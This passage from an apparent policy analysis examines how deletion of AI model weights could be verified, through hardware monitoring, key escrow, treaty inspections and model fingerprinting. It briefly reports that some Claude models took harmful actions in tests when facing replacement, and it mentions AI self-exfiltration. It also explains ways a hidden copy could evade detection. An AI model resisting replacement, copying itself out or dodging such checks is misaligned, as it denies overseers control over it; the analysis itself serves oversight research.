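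Baker and colleagues give no comparable timetable, and their doubts about the security features inside chips also apply to monitoring devices outside them. The two views are compatible, because a device that can be built in a few months may still not be trustworthy enough to stake national security on. Harack and colleagues also say that the difficulty, cost and time of installing network monitoring at scale are still uncertain. Their forecast assumes a serious effort, and nearly a year later the gateway still had no working prototype.

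Scher and colleagues would start with current technology, putting chips in known buildings with inspectors present. They would allow remote monitoring once the chips were more secure, which they estimate would take two to five years of research, plus one or two more to refit existing chips. That order seems sensible, since cameras and guards already work in nuclear plants.

The scale each proposal covers matters more for detecting a hidden copy. Baker and colleagues warn that measurements of electricity use are imprecise enough for a small operation to hide within the margin of error. They think only network taps or security features inside the chips might reveal small-scale use of a leading model, and both work only on chips the verifier already knows about.

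### Smaller models and missing chips

An owner could make a hidden model easier to run by distilling it into a smaller one. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 50 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a single H100. The treaty partly addresses this, because distillation is a form of training and any training above 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need approval. Someone with a secret cluster wouldn't ask for approval, but 16 H100s take about a week to do 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so a small cluster would take a long time to produce a very capable new model. Compressing the existing weights takes far less computing, and the treaty would hardly affect it.

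A more serious objection is that states would never find all the chips. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s in 2023 and at least 1.5 million in 2024. Suppose a register covered 99.9 per cent of those 2 million chips. The missing 0.1 per cent would be 2,000 chips, enough for

$$\frac{2{,}000}{16} = 125$$

clusters that could each run the model. A register that was good enough to prevent large-scale training could still be nearly useless against a hidden copy.

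Scher and colleagues reply that states have many ways to search for chips, including sales records, electricity use, interviews with technicians and inspections at short notice. They would not rely on owners to come forward, and they argue that the number of unmonitored chips matters more than the percentage. They concede that a government could undermine the search in its own country. This is probably the hardest case, because the government most likely to hide a model would also be running the search.

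Verification gets a little easier over time because AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years. Someone with a secret cluster would eventually need replacements from a supply chain that inspectors were tracking. The owner could delay this by running the chips rarely or buying spares in advance.

### Cheaper hardware

Time also helps the person hiding the model, because computers get better. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of control, the treaty would have to lower its threshold at the same pace, from 16 chips to

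$$\frac{16}{3^3} \approx 0.6$$

after three years. By then it would cover a single chip, and consumer computers would be next. This is why the treaty would also ban some AI research, which Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea.

Even a fully effective research ban wouldn't stop the owner of a hidden copy from running it, because that takes only enough cheap memory, not a better way to train models. The best graphics cards for gaming now have 32 gigabytes, so 16 of them could just about hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits each. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful consumer cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and that an agreement may have to regulate them or have manufacturers limit what the cards can do. Either measure would affect millions of people who only want to play games.

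Baker and colleagues don't expect anyone to be able to hold back a given level of AI ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences. On this view, chip controls could still be worthwhile against a hidden copy if they prevented its large-scale use for several years. That is a more modest aim than deletion, and governments should probably say so.

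### Exposure of secrets

Companies and armies would worry that inspectors might steal what they were supposed to guard, since a network tap gives access to the traffic a spy would want. The gateway would therefore give the verifier only hashes, but even hashes can reveal something if the contents are easy to guess. A language model typically has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token and the surrounding data were predictable, the verifier could compute all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and look up which token was sent. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by hashing many packets together, for example 100 at a time, which leaves far too many combinations to try.

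The devices could contain hidden spying equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published designs that both sides can examine, and taking some of the devices apart to check them. Harack and colleagues would have the parties jointly build a neutral data centre to analyse the evidence, so that neither side could see the other's data. They also describe chips that would use keys from both sides to encrypt any weights before they leave the chip, which would make controlling the keys as important as controlling the machines.

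Military data centres are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues would allow different rules at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Some such arrangement may be necessary to get any powerful state to sign. But an army that wanted to keep a banned model would put it where foreign inspectors were least likely to go, and a single server would be enough to run it.

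## Holding the weights in escrow instead of deleting them

Escrow is stricter than guarding the machine that holds the weights, because a guarded machine can usually still run the model. In escrow, the developer encrypts the weights, several custodians each hold part of the key, and nobody can run the model unless enough of them agree to release it. Most of the arguments for and against escrow come from the fact that the custodians could reverse it years later, unlike a true deletion.

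### Reasons to keep a dangerous model

An investigator who suspects that a company built a new model from a banned one needs the old weights for comparison, but a deletion order can destroy them, as the Everalbum case showed. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, so it could be legally required both to delete a model and to keep it. An outside custodian could ease this conflict by preserving the evidence while the company no longer had a usable copy of the model.

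Governments might want to be able to restore their models if an agreement fails. A state would presumably give up a valuable model more readily if it could recover the weights after a rival broke the rules.

Some developers want to keep their old models anyway. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that some users prefer older models, and another was that researchers want to compare them with newer ones. In tests, some Claude models had also taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic added that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which it called the most speculative reason.

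Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes an exception to the promise for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, so the company apparently wouldn't use the promise to justify defying a deletion order. The company also commits to look for a way to preserve the weights if it ceases to exist. Mowshowitz had suggested in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it commit to having others take over in that case, which would be a form of outside custody.

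Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, thinks Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise. He imagines a company discovering, some time after releasing a model, that the model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, because somebody could steal them or an AI could copy them out. He also rejects preserving models so that they don't resist being replaced, arguing that a company that has to placate an AI should never have deployed it.

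His warning about theft seems right for readable weights on a developer's own servers, but it applies less to an encrypted copy that the developer can't open. A reader commenting on *On model weight preservation* proposes keeping dangerous weights offline and encrypted, "the same way as smallpox vials", so that researchers can study what went wrong.

### The procedure

No standard procedure exists, but a careful one might go like this:

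1. The developer stops using the model, and inspectors make an inventory of the copies.
2. The custodians jointly create a key that none of them ever sees whole.
3. Inspectors take one copy to a machine with no network connection, check its hash against the one the developer declared earlier, and watch the machine encrypt it.
4. The developer erases all its other copies, and the inspectors destroy the machine that did the encrypting.
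5. The custodians store the encrypted file and their parts of the key, and release the weights only under rules that the parties have agreed in writing.

The hash check stops the developer from depositing a worthless file. Verifying that the other copies have been erased is as hard with escrow as with ordinary deletion.

The rules should distinguish between returning the weights and letting someone study them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of a method suited to study. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, the UK AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions, and the non-profit OpenMined put both inside the protected area of a chip. The method lets an evaluator get results without seeing the weights or showing the developer the questions. The evaluation took under two hours after setup.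 The trial was a rehearsal, however, and a real test would depend on hardware that a state might be able to break into.

### Splitting the key

Cutting a key into pieces is a poor way to share it. If five custodians each held a fifth of a 256-bit key, any four of them together would have only about 51 bits left to guess. At a billion billion guesses per second, they could try every possibility in about three thousandths of a second.

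The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a much better method in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point. To let any *t* custodians recover a key *s*, someone picks a random polynomial of degree *t* − 1 whose value at zero is *s*:

$$f(x) = s + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + \dots + a_{t-1} x^{t-1} \pmod p$$

The *a*'s are random numbers, and *p* is a prime number larger than any possible key. "Mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. The first custodian receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on.

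Take three custodians, any two of whom should be able to recover the key. Let *p* be 11, the key 7 and the random slope 5:

$$f(x) = 7 + 5x \pmod{11}, \qquad f(1) = 1, \quad f(2) = 6, \quad f(3) = 0$$

If the first two custodians meet, they can calculate that the line rises by 6 − 1 = 5 at each step. Its value at zero is therefore 1 − 5 = −4, which becomes 7 when they add 11.

The first custodian knows only that *f*(1) = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would have to be 1, and if the key were 2, the slope would have to be 10, because 2 + 10 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the custodian has learned nothing about the key, and more computing power wouldn't help. The same holds for any group of fewer than *t* custodians, however large the numbers.

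### A key that nobody has seen

Whoever picks the polynomial knows the key and could write it on a slip of paper. The custodians can avoid this by each choosing a random line and giving every custodian one value from it. Each custodian then adds up the values it has received:

| Who chose the line | Line | Value for custodian 1 | Value for custodian 2 | Value for custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
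| Custodian 1 | 3 + 2*x* | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Custodian 2 | 9 + *x* | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Custodian 3 | 6 + 2*x* | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| **Sum (mod 11)** | 7 + 5*x* | **1** | **6** | **0** |

These are the same shares as before. The key is 3 + 9 + 6 = 18, or 7 after subtracting 11, but nobody has had to calculate it. Each custodian knows only its own contribution, which reveals nothing about the total. A dishonest custodian could hand out values that don't lie on one line, so real versions let the others check the values.

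The machine that encrypts the weights also needs a key. The custodians can publish a public key, which can encrypt the weights but not decrypt them, and hold the matching private key as shares. In practice, the machine would encrypt a terabyte of weights with an ordinary symmetric key, then encrypt that key with the public key. The inspectors should destroy the machine afterward because it would briefly hold the symmetric key, which can decrypt the weights.

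The parties could also skip encryption and apply Shamir's method directly to the weights, treating the file as a long series of numbers. Each share would then be as big as the model. Five custodians would store 5 terabytes in total, which is affordable. *Proof of retention*, a post about preserving retired models, estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model costs a few hundred dollars a year. There would be no cipher to break in 30 years' time, and a thief would have to steal several terabytes instead of several slips of paper. This seems the better choice for a file as small as a model.

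### Choosing the custodians

The number of custodians who must agree affects two risks in opposite directions. Suppose each custodian has a 5 per cent chance of leaking its share over some period, and a separate 5 per cent chance of losing it:

| Custodians needed | Chance that enough shares leak to open the file | Chance that nobody can ever open it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
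| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

The last figure would be unacceptable for a bank that protected its customers' money this way, but losing the key to a model that somebody had wanted to delete would only complete the deletion of that copy. The parties can therefore set the threshold high.

The calculation assumes that the custodians act independently, which no formula can guarantee. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) discusses splitting a key among several institutions in China to protect the identities of people behind AI agents. In practice, the state would appoint all the institutions, so their independence would be "institutional, not mathematical". The paper also describes the burden of managing and replacing shares, and the risk that a legitimate request fails because too few institutions are available.

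Rival states could reduce the problem by splitting the key in two stages. Each side would first take half of the key, with both halves needed to open the file, and would then divide its half among its own agencies. Either side could make the file permanently unreadable by destroying its half.

The custodians can also replace their shares periodically without changing the key, by adding a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0. A thief who stole one share this year and another next year couldn't combine them. But custodians who secretly kept their old shares could still combine those, and no test can show that they didn't keep them.

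### Proposals for joint custody

Proposals for shared control of weights mostly concern models still in development or use. The proposal closest to escrow is "model locking", from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). AI chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody could run the model outside authorised environments until an oversight body supplied a key. The body might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. Researchers could still train and test the model on the approved chips.

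This has a big advantage over escrow that starts with a deletion order, because readable weights would never exist outside those chips. But it wouldn't cover models that already exist, and it relies on chips from which their owner cannot extract secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar scheme, in which only specified chips can decrypt a model, and doubts that it would withstand physical attacks unless engineers made the chips much tougher.

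The same study suggests dividing the weights between two parties or data centres. An internationally monitored centre could hold one layer of the model and do that part of every calculation, while a country ran the rest in secret. This would greatly reduce the need for inspection, but one layer may be too little to hold back, because a country with all the other layers could probably train a replacement at a small fraction of the original cost. Shamir's shares don't have this weakness, but nobody can run a model quickly while it is in that form.

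*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint international computing cluster, secure enough to resist state spies. The cluster might send the trained weights to licensed organisations in each member country. The paper compares this to President Eisenhower's 1950s idea of an international bank that would hold nuclear material. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that hardware custody of weights could help states verify promises about who has access to a model.

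Other assets are easier to put in escrow. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider whether the United States could reassure its rivals by depositing money or AI chips with a third party, and forfeiting them if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They call the idea speculative and see three difficulties. The United States could wait to attack until it got the deposit back. A deposit small enough to be politically acceptable might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made rich. A country with such AI might also take the deposit back by force.

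Chips suit the scheme fairly well because their owner could keep using them remotely while another country could seize them if necessary. Weights would be a poor deposit because the state depositing them could keep a copy.

### The smallpox repositories

Governments have previously agreed to destroy something and then kept it, as they did with variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and recommended restricting the remaining virus to two sites. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is now at VECTOR, a Russian institute in Siberia. According to WHO, its member states decided in 1996 to destroy the stock in June 1999.

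The smallpox virus was originally due to be destroyed by 1999, but it still exists. In 2011 the World Health Assembly postponed setting a new date for three years, while reaffirming that the virus should be destroyed once "crucial research" was finished (CIDRAP News, *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction*, 2011). In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus, with the next review due by 2029 (WHO, *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*).

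Inertia is only part of the reason for the delay. WHO's *Progress reports* record that member states saw benefits from the research during outbreaks of mpox, a related disease, and that the advisory committee wants more work on drugs. But researchers can nearly always think of another useful experiment, so an escrow meant to last until research was complete could easily become permanent. The parties could instead require the custodians to destroy their shares on a fixed date unless they voted to continue.

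WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list 15 inspections of the two sites between 2009 and May 2026. WHO is supposed to inspect each site every two years, but it didn't visit VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, presumably in part because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The latest inspection in Atlanta found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO (2026). The inspections cover safety and security, so they can show that a laboratory looks after its virus properly, but not that there is no virus elsewhere.

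Smallpox virus also turned up elsewhere. On 1 July 2014, a scientist preparing for a laboratory move opened cardboard boxes at the back of a cold room near Washington and found 327 vials, six of them labeled as variola or a milder form of it. Judging by the labels, the vials were made between about 1946 and 1964. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose laboratories shared the cold room, found that it had not made a complete inventory when the virus was consolidated or in 2003, when new controls on dangerous pathogens took effect (FDA, 2016). No single person was responsible for the room. The CDC destroyed the six vials in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

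Nobody seems to have hidden these vials on purpose. They sat in a government building for decades while diplomats debated the future of the two official stocks. An old backup of a model could survive in the same way, and it might be labeled even less clearly.

Destroying the official stocks wouldn't eliminate the risk of smallpox either, because scientists have published the virus's genome. Damon and her coauthors, quoted in The Scientist's *Researchers*, thought the published genome and advances in synthetic biology made it questionable whether final destruction was feasible.

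### The one-tonne allowance

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states keep some Schedule 1 chemicals, the ones it controls most tightly. Part VI of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows each state up to 1 tonne in total for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. A state may acquire no more than 1 tonne a year, including anything it withdraws from old weapons stocks.

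Most production must take place at a single small facility. Each of its reaction vessels may hold at most 100 litres, and those larger than 5 litres may hold at most 500 litres combined. The state declares the facility's location and equipment, and reports every year what it made, used and stored and what it plans to make next. Inspectors visit, and instruments monitor the site. A state may transfer these chemicals only to another member, usually with 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on.

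Several of these rules would suit an AI escrow, including the single approved site, the declared purposes and the ban on passing anything on. The quantity limit would not, because weights have no equivalent of a small quantity. The limit works for chemical weapons because a tonne is small beside the 27,770 tonnes the United States once declared, and because a state would need far more to fight a war with nerve agent. Even so, the treaty tolerates small risks. A laboratory making less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine needs no declaration, although 100 grams is about 25 times what the Salisbury perfume bottle may have held.

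### Hidden copies, theft and quick return

Escrow controls only the deposited copy, so it does no more than deletion about a copy that somebody has kept elsewhere.

The deposit also increases the risk of theft, since thieves know that the model still exists and who holds the shares. *Proof of retention* proposes a safer method for developers who only want to show that they have preserved a model. The developer would regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still has the file, without making any new copies. An auditor would first have to confirm that the file was the real model. This could reassure people who want Anthropic to keep its promise, but it wouldn't help when the goal is to prevent a developer from running the model.

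Custodians under attack could destroy their shares. If any three of five shares can open the file, destroying three keeps an attacker out. Patell and Guest think this offers some protection for other kinds of deposit, because an aggressor would have to strike the custodian and its main target at the same time. But a custodian that gives in to threats may hand over its share instead.

The speed of return is harder to deal with. A state that had deleted its only copy would have to train the model again, but custodians could return a deposited copy within minutes of agreeing to release it. If an agreement between two states broke down, each would have reason to get its model back before the other did. The parties could require a waiting period of several months, but that wouldn't stop a state able to seize enough shares.

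Escrow may still improve on deletion by giving people less reason to cheat. In the earlier example, only a penalty above $20 billion would deter a company from keeping a hidden copy worth $1 billion. Suppose $800 million of that value came from the chance to use the model again if the rules changed. Escrow would preserve most of that chance, leaving perhaps $200 million to gain from a hidden copy, so a penalty above $4 billion would be enough. Engineers who opposed the deletion would also have less reason to save the model secretly. The effect would be much weaker on a government that wanted to use the model now, since it couldn't open the escrowed copy.

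## Checking for hidden or remade copies after a deletion

After a developer has erased or locked up every copy on its list, the verifier still has to look for copies that were never listed. To find undeclared weapons, arms inspectors can visit a suspicious site at short notice or compare a country's declaration with everything else they know about the country. An AI verifier could use both of these established methods, and could also watch for signs that someone is running the model.

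### Challenge inspections

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, even one that no declaration mentions. It has to say which rule it thinks the other state has broken and give its reasons. The treaty then sets a fast timetable.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of receiving the request | The Executive Council can vote to stop the inspection |
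| At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | The host learns which site they want to see |
| 12 hours after they arrive | The host must have started recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 hours after they arrive | The host must have brought them to the edge of the site |
| 108 hours after they arrive | The host must have let them in |
| 84 hours after they get in | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

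The Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. The rule is sensible because a suspect with a few allies on the Council can't block an inspection.

The host may still protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation. Inspectors may take air and soil samples around the edge of the site while they wait. They may also check departing vehicles, but they may not search people who leave or their private cars.

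These concessions are tolerable for chemical weapons, since a lorry full of shells would have to pass the inspectors and contaminated soil would stay where it was. For model weights, they are close to fatal. The covered and logged-off computers are the ones an inspector would most want to examine, and an employee could walk out with a memory card. If the host took the full 108 hours to let inspectors in, a 10-gigabit link, which moves a 1-terabyte model in 800 seconds, would have time to send out

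$$\frac{108 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds}}{800 \text{ seconds}} = 486$$

copies.

It's also unclear how well the procedure would work in practice. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. States have preferred less formal missions, for example in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. The OPCW's own staff cannot start an investigation, so a state has to request it (OPCW, 2025).

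Their reluctance is understandable. A state that requests a challenge inspection has to accuse another government openly and reveal some of what its spies know, and the Council later considers whether it abused the right. If inspectors found nothing, a guilty state might look innocent. The OPCW keeps its inspectors in training, and 13 of them practised with live agents in Slovakia in May 2025. But at the end of that month, 51 of the 193 members had not said where an inspection team should enter the country. Safety concerns can cause much longer delays. The OPCW (2026) reports that it postponed a visit to undeclared items at a Syrian military base in 2025 and got there only in January 2026.

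### Inspections and informants in a draft AI treaty

Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in their draft AI treaty on those in the Convention, with some changes that better suit model weights. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision, and in the meantime officials could search people as well as vehicles leaving the site. But a 10-gigabit link could still send out 108 copies in a day, so inspection rules for weights should also require the host to disconnect the site from outside networks at once.

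The draft's voting rule is worse, because an inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Each could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country per year, unless the council changes the number. Twenty might be plenty for suspicious data centres, but a drive holding a copy of the weights could be in any of millions of places in a country.

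Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on someone telling them where to look. Under the draft, governments would pass intelligence to a central office and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring. Satellites can find a large building, but they can't show what is on a disk inside it. People are a more promising source, because somebody had to make the hidden copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as usable within a year.

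The draft would cancel any contract that stopped a whistleblower from reporting a violation, and would offer asylum and safe travel to whistleblowers and their families, but it doesn't promise them money. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites an American programme that does, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. A similar reward might persuade an engineer to report a hidden model, although Scher and colleagues warn that other governments could see it as paying their citizens to defect.

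A determined government could prevent employees from contacting the verifier. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial solution, since these would give everyone an ordinary reason to be alone with an inspector. A team that held ten interviews a day could speak to 500 people with access to the weights in ten working weeks. Scher and colleagues would allow the researcher's home state to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. That seems like a mistake if the state is the suspect, because few engineers would reveal a government secret with an official in the room.

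### Judging a country's declaration as a whole

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for undeclared nuclear work by checking whether all its information about a country is consistent. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information: what the state reports, what the agency's inspectors see and measure, and a third stream that includes news, scientific papers, the agency's own databases and information that other states volunteer. Analysts compare the streams and reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year. A state hiding nuclear work therefore has to keep its reports consistent with sources it doesn't control.

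In 1992, North Korea declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, in 1990. Plutonium changes in composition as it decays, so chemists can estimate when it was separated, and the IAEA's samples pointed to several occasions. Satellite pictures also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. When the IAEA demanded access in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA had shown that the declaration was incomplete, but it couldn't find out how much plutonium North Korea had left out.

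Krawec reviews 24 IAEA tools and discusses AI versions of three in detail. She considers a public database the most feasible. The IAEA's database collects news, company announcements, journal articles and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then correct the tags. Independent researchers could build something similar for AI without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by developers, on matters such as misuse and outside audits, as moderately feasible. She considers a confidential inventory of all the hardware in each data centre, including storage, the least feasible because it would need an international body with the power to demand it.

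None of these would list copies of a model, but together they could expose a false declaration. Suppose a developer declared that no outsider had ever held the weights, but an inspector found a paper in the database describing experiments that outsiders had run with the model on their own servers. Or suppose the developer declared 380 drives when its supplier had delivered 400. In either case, the inspector would have a specific discrepancy to ask about. However, a hidden file leaves its owner little to explain away. A secret nuclear programme needs uranium, factories and specialised staff for years, while a secret copy needs one drive that any computer shop sells. Files also don't reveal their age through decay, as plutonium does, and their owner can change the dates on them.

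### Recognising a model from its answers

Using a hidden model might expose it, because models give measurably different answers even to trivial questions. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things like a random number from 1 to 100, a colour or a city, in four languages and up to 30 times each. The answers were far from random. When asked for a number in English, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

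Bruckner compared how often each answer appeared in a service's output with the pattern for the model the service claimed to be running. With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine matches and wrongly accepted the same share of false ones. Using about 240 one-word answers instead of the full set raised both rates to 9.5 per cent. The study, which cost $34.44, also found that a model the company Writer sold as its own was indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical result, not an accusation.

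A verifier using this method would have to collect the reference answers before the deletion, because nobody could query the model afterwards. A deletion order should probably require this step, because it would take little effort and the answers would be no use to anyone trying to rebuild the model.

The owner could also change the model's answers by training it further. Bruckner found that an Nvidia model made from Llama 3.3 answered more like Qwen models than like any Llama model. Bruckner's test put models in the right family 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance. It left out models that always reason before they answer.

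Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, tried to recognise derived models in particular. Their method puts spelling mistakes into a few prompts and measures how the answers change:

1. The verifier takes four programming prompts and makes four misspelled versions of each.
2. It collects ten answers to every version from both the original model and the suspect, and a separate program converts each answer into a list of numbers.
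3. For each of the 16 misspelled prompts, it averages the lists and calculates how far, and in which direction, the average moved from the answers to the correct prompt.
4. It subtracts each model's average movement, so that only its reaction to the particular mistake remains, and compares the two models.

If $r_i$ is a model's movement after misspelling $i$, scaled to a standard length, and $\bar r$ is its average movement, the score is

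$$\tau = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \left(r_i^{\text{original}} - \bar r^{\text{original}}\right) \cdot \left(r_i^{\text{suspect}} - \bar r^{\text{suspect}}\right).$$

A high score suggests that the suspect model was derived from the original. With the threshold set to flag no more than 1 per cent of unrelated models, the method identified about 40 per cent of the derived models. A method with access to the models' internals identified about 63 per cent on the same benchmark.

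When nearly all suspects are innocent, even a 1 per cent rate of false accusations can produce far more false accusations than correct ones. Suppose a verifier tested 10,000 online services and 10 of them secretly ran versions of the banned model. It would expect to catch 4 of the 10 and to accuse about 100 innocent services. The resulting list might be acceptable for deciding which services to investigate, but it would be very poor evidence for punishing anyone.

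Published error rates may also be too low for models that a method's designers haven't seen. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether the number of tokens a service counts in a prompt could reveal a model's family. The test made no errors on the models its designers used to develop it. On new models, it could assess only half the pairs, and it recognised only half of the related pairs among them.

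All these methods require the verifier to query the suspect model. A public service would allow that, but an intelligence agency running a banned model on its own servers wouldn't. The verifier might have only text or code from the model that the agency had released, perhaps in a cyberattack. Bruckner cites an earlier study that matched full-length chat answers to the right one of five models 97 per cent of the time. Picking from thousands of possible models would be much harder, and the agency could use a permitted model to rewrite the text before releasing it.

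### Unexplained computing

A verifier could also look for computing that nobody has declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from anyone studying the electricity grid. But 16 H100s, enough to run a trillion-parameter model, would draw only about

$$130 \text{ MW} \times \frac{16}{100{,}000} \approx 21 \text{ kW},$$

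or roughly as much as seven electric kettles.

Counting chips also leaves a big gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and expects that researchers could trace most of the rest. Around a million would still be untraced, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16 if they were all as powerful as H100s. The paper doesn't fully rule out a hidden site with the computing power of as many as 100,000 H100s, although it considers such a site difficult to conceal.

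Baker and colleagues suggest looking for the economic, scientific or military effects of secret AI use. An army that suddenly found hundreds of new software flaws might be using a banned model. But good programmers or a permitted model could also have found them, so this evidence would rarely be conclusive.

None of these checks would reveal a copy that sits unused on a drive. The copy does no harm while it is unused, but its owner can start running it once inspectors stop looking.

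### How much an empty search should reassure anyone

Suppose the verifier searches and finds nothing. How much safer should it feel? Let *h* be the chance that a hidden copy existed before the search, and *d* the chance that the search would have found it. If the search never produces a false alarm, the chance that a copy remains is

$$\frac{h(1-d)}{(1-h) + h(1-d)} = \frac{h(1-d)}{1-hd}.$$

If *h* is 20 per cent, 200 of every 1,000 similar cases involve a hidden copy. Searches with a 90 per cent chance of success would find a copy in 180 of those cases and miss it in 20. That leaves 820 searches that find nothing, of which 20 (about 2 per cent) would have missed a copy. If the chance of success were only 10 per cent, 980 searches would find nothing, and 180 of them (about 18 per cent) would have missed a copy. The second verifier would have learned almost nothing from an empty search, because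 the chance of a hidden copy was 20 per cent before it began.

| Chance of a hidden copy before the search | After an empty search with *d* = 90% | With *d* = 50% | With *d* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% | 18% |
| 60% | 13% | 43% | 57% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either number for a deleted model. Governments would also disagree about *h*. An ally might start at 5 per cent and a rival at 60, and a weak search would barely change the gap between them.

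There are good reasons to expect *d* to be much lower for files than for chemical weapons. Inspectors have to choose the right building, the copy has to be there when they get in, and they have to recognise it. If the chances of these were 30, 60 and 50 per cent, the search would succeed with probability

$$0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.09.$$

All three chances would be higher for chemical shells, which are bulky and leave residue. Even so, 90 per cent would be a generous estimate for chemical weapons, given how long Syria's weapons stayed hidden.

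Repeating a weak search would help if every attempt had an independent chance of success. It would take 22 searches, each with a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden copy, to match one search with a 90 per cent chance. In practice, inspectors would probably return to the same kinds of places, and could miss a drive in an engineer's attic all 22 times. A whistleblower who knew about the drive would help more than any number of further visits to data centres.

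### Training the model again

The people who trained a deleted model could make it again if they still had the data and code, just as chemists could remake a weapon after its stockpile was destroyed. A deletion order could cover the data and code too, but someone could also copy those files. Retraining is easier to notice than copying, but it becomes harder to notice as methods improve and need less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, which would take 16 H100s roughly ten years. If the computing needed for the same ability fell by a factor of three each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally able model in about four and a half months. A leading model would take far more computing, but a verifier would still have to monitor chips for years after the deletion.

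Governments have tried before to stop experts from misusing what they know. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they set up the International Science and Technology Center to give Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work, and a 1992 American law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological and other advanced fields. Scher and colleagues propose tracking where former AI researchers work, and suggest that paying them well could also help. This might persuade most of them not to rebuild a banned model, but they would still know how to do it and remember which experiments had failed. A second attempt would therefore probably need less time and computing than the first.
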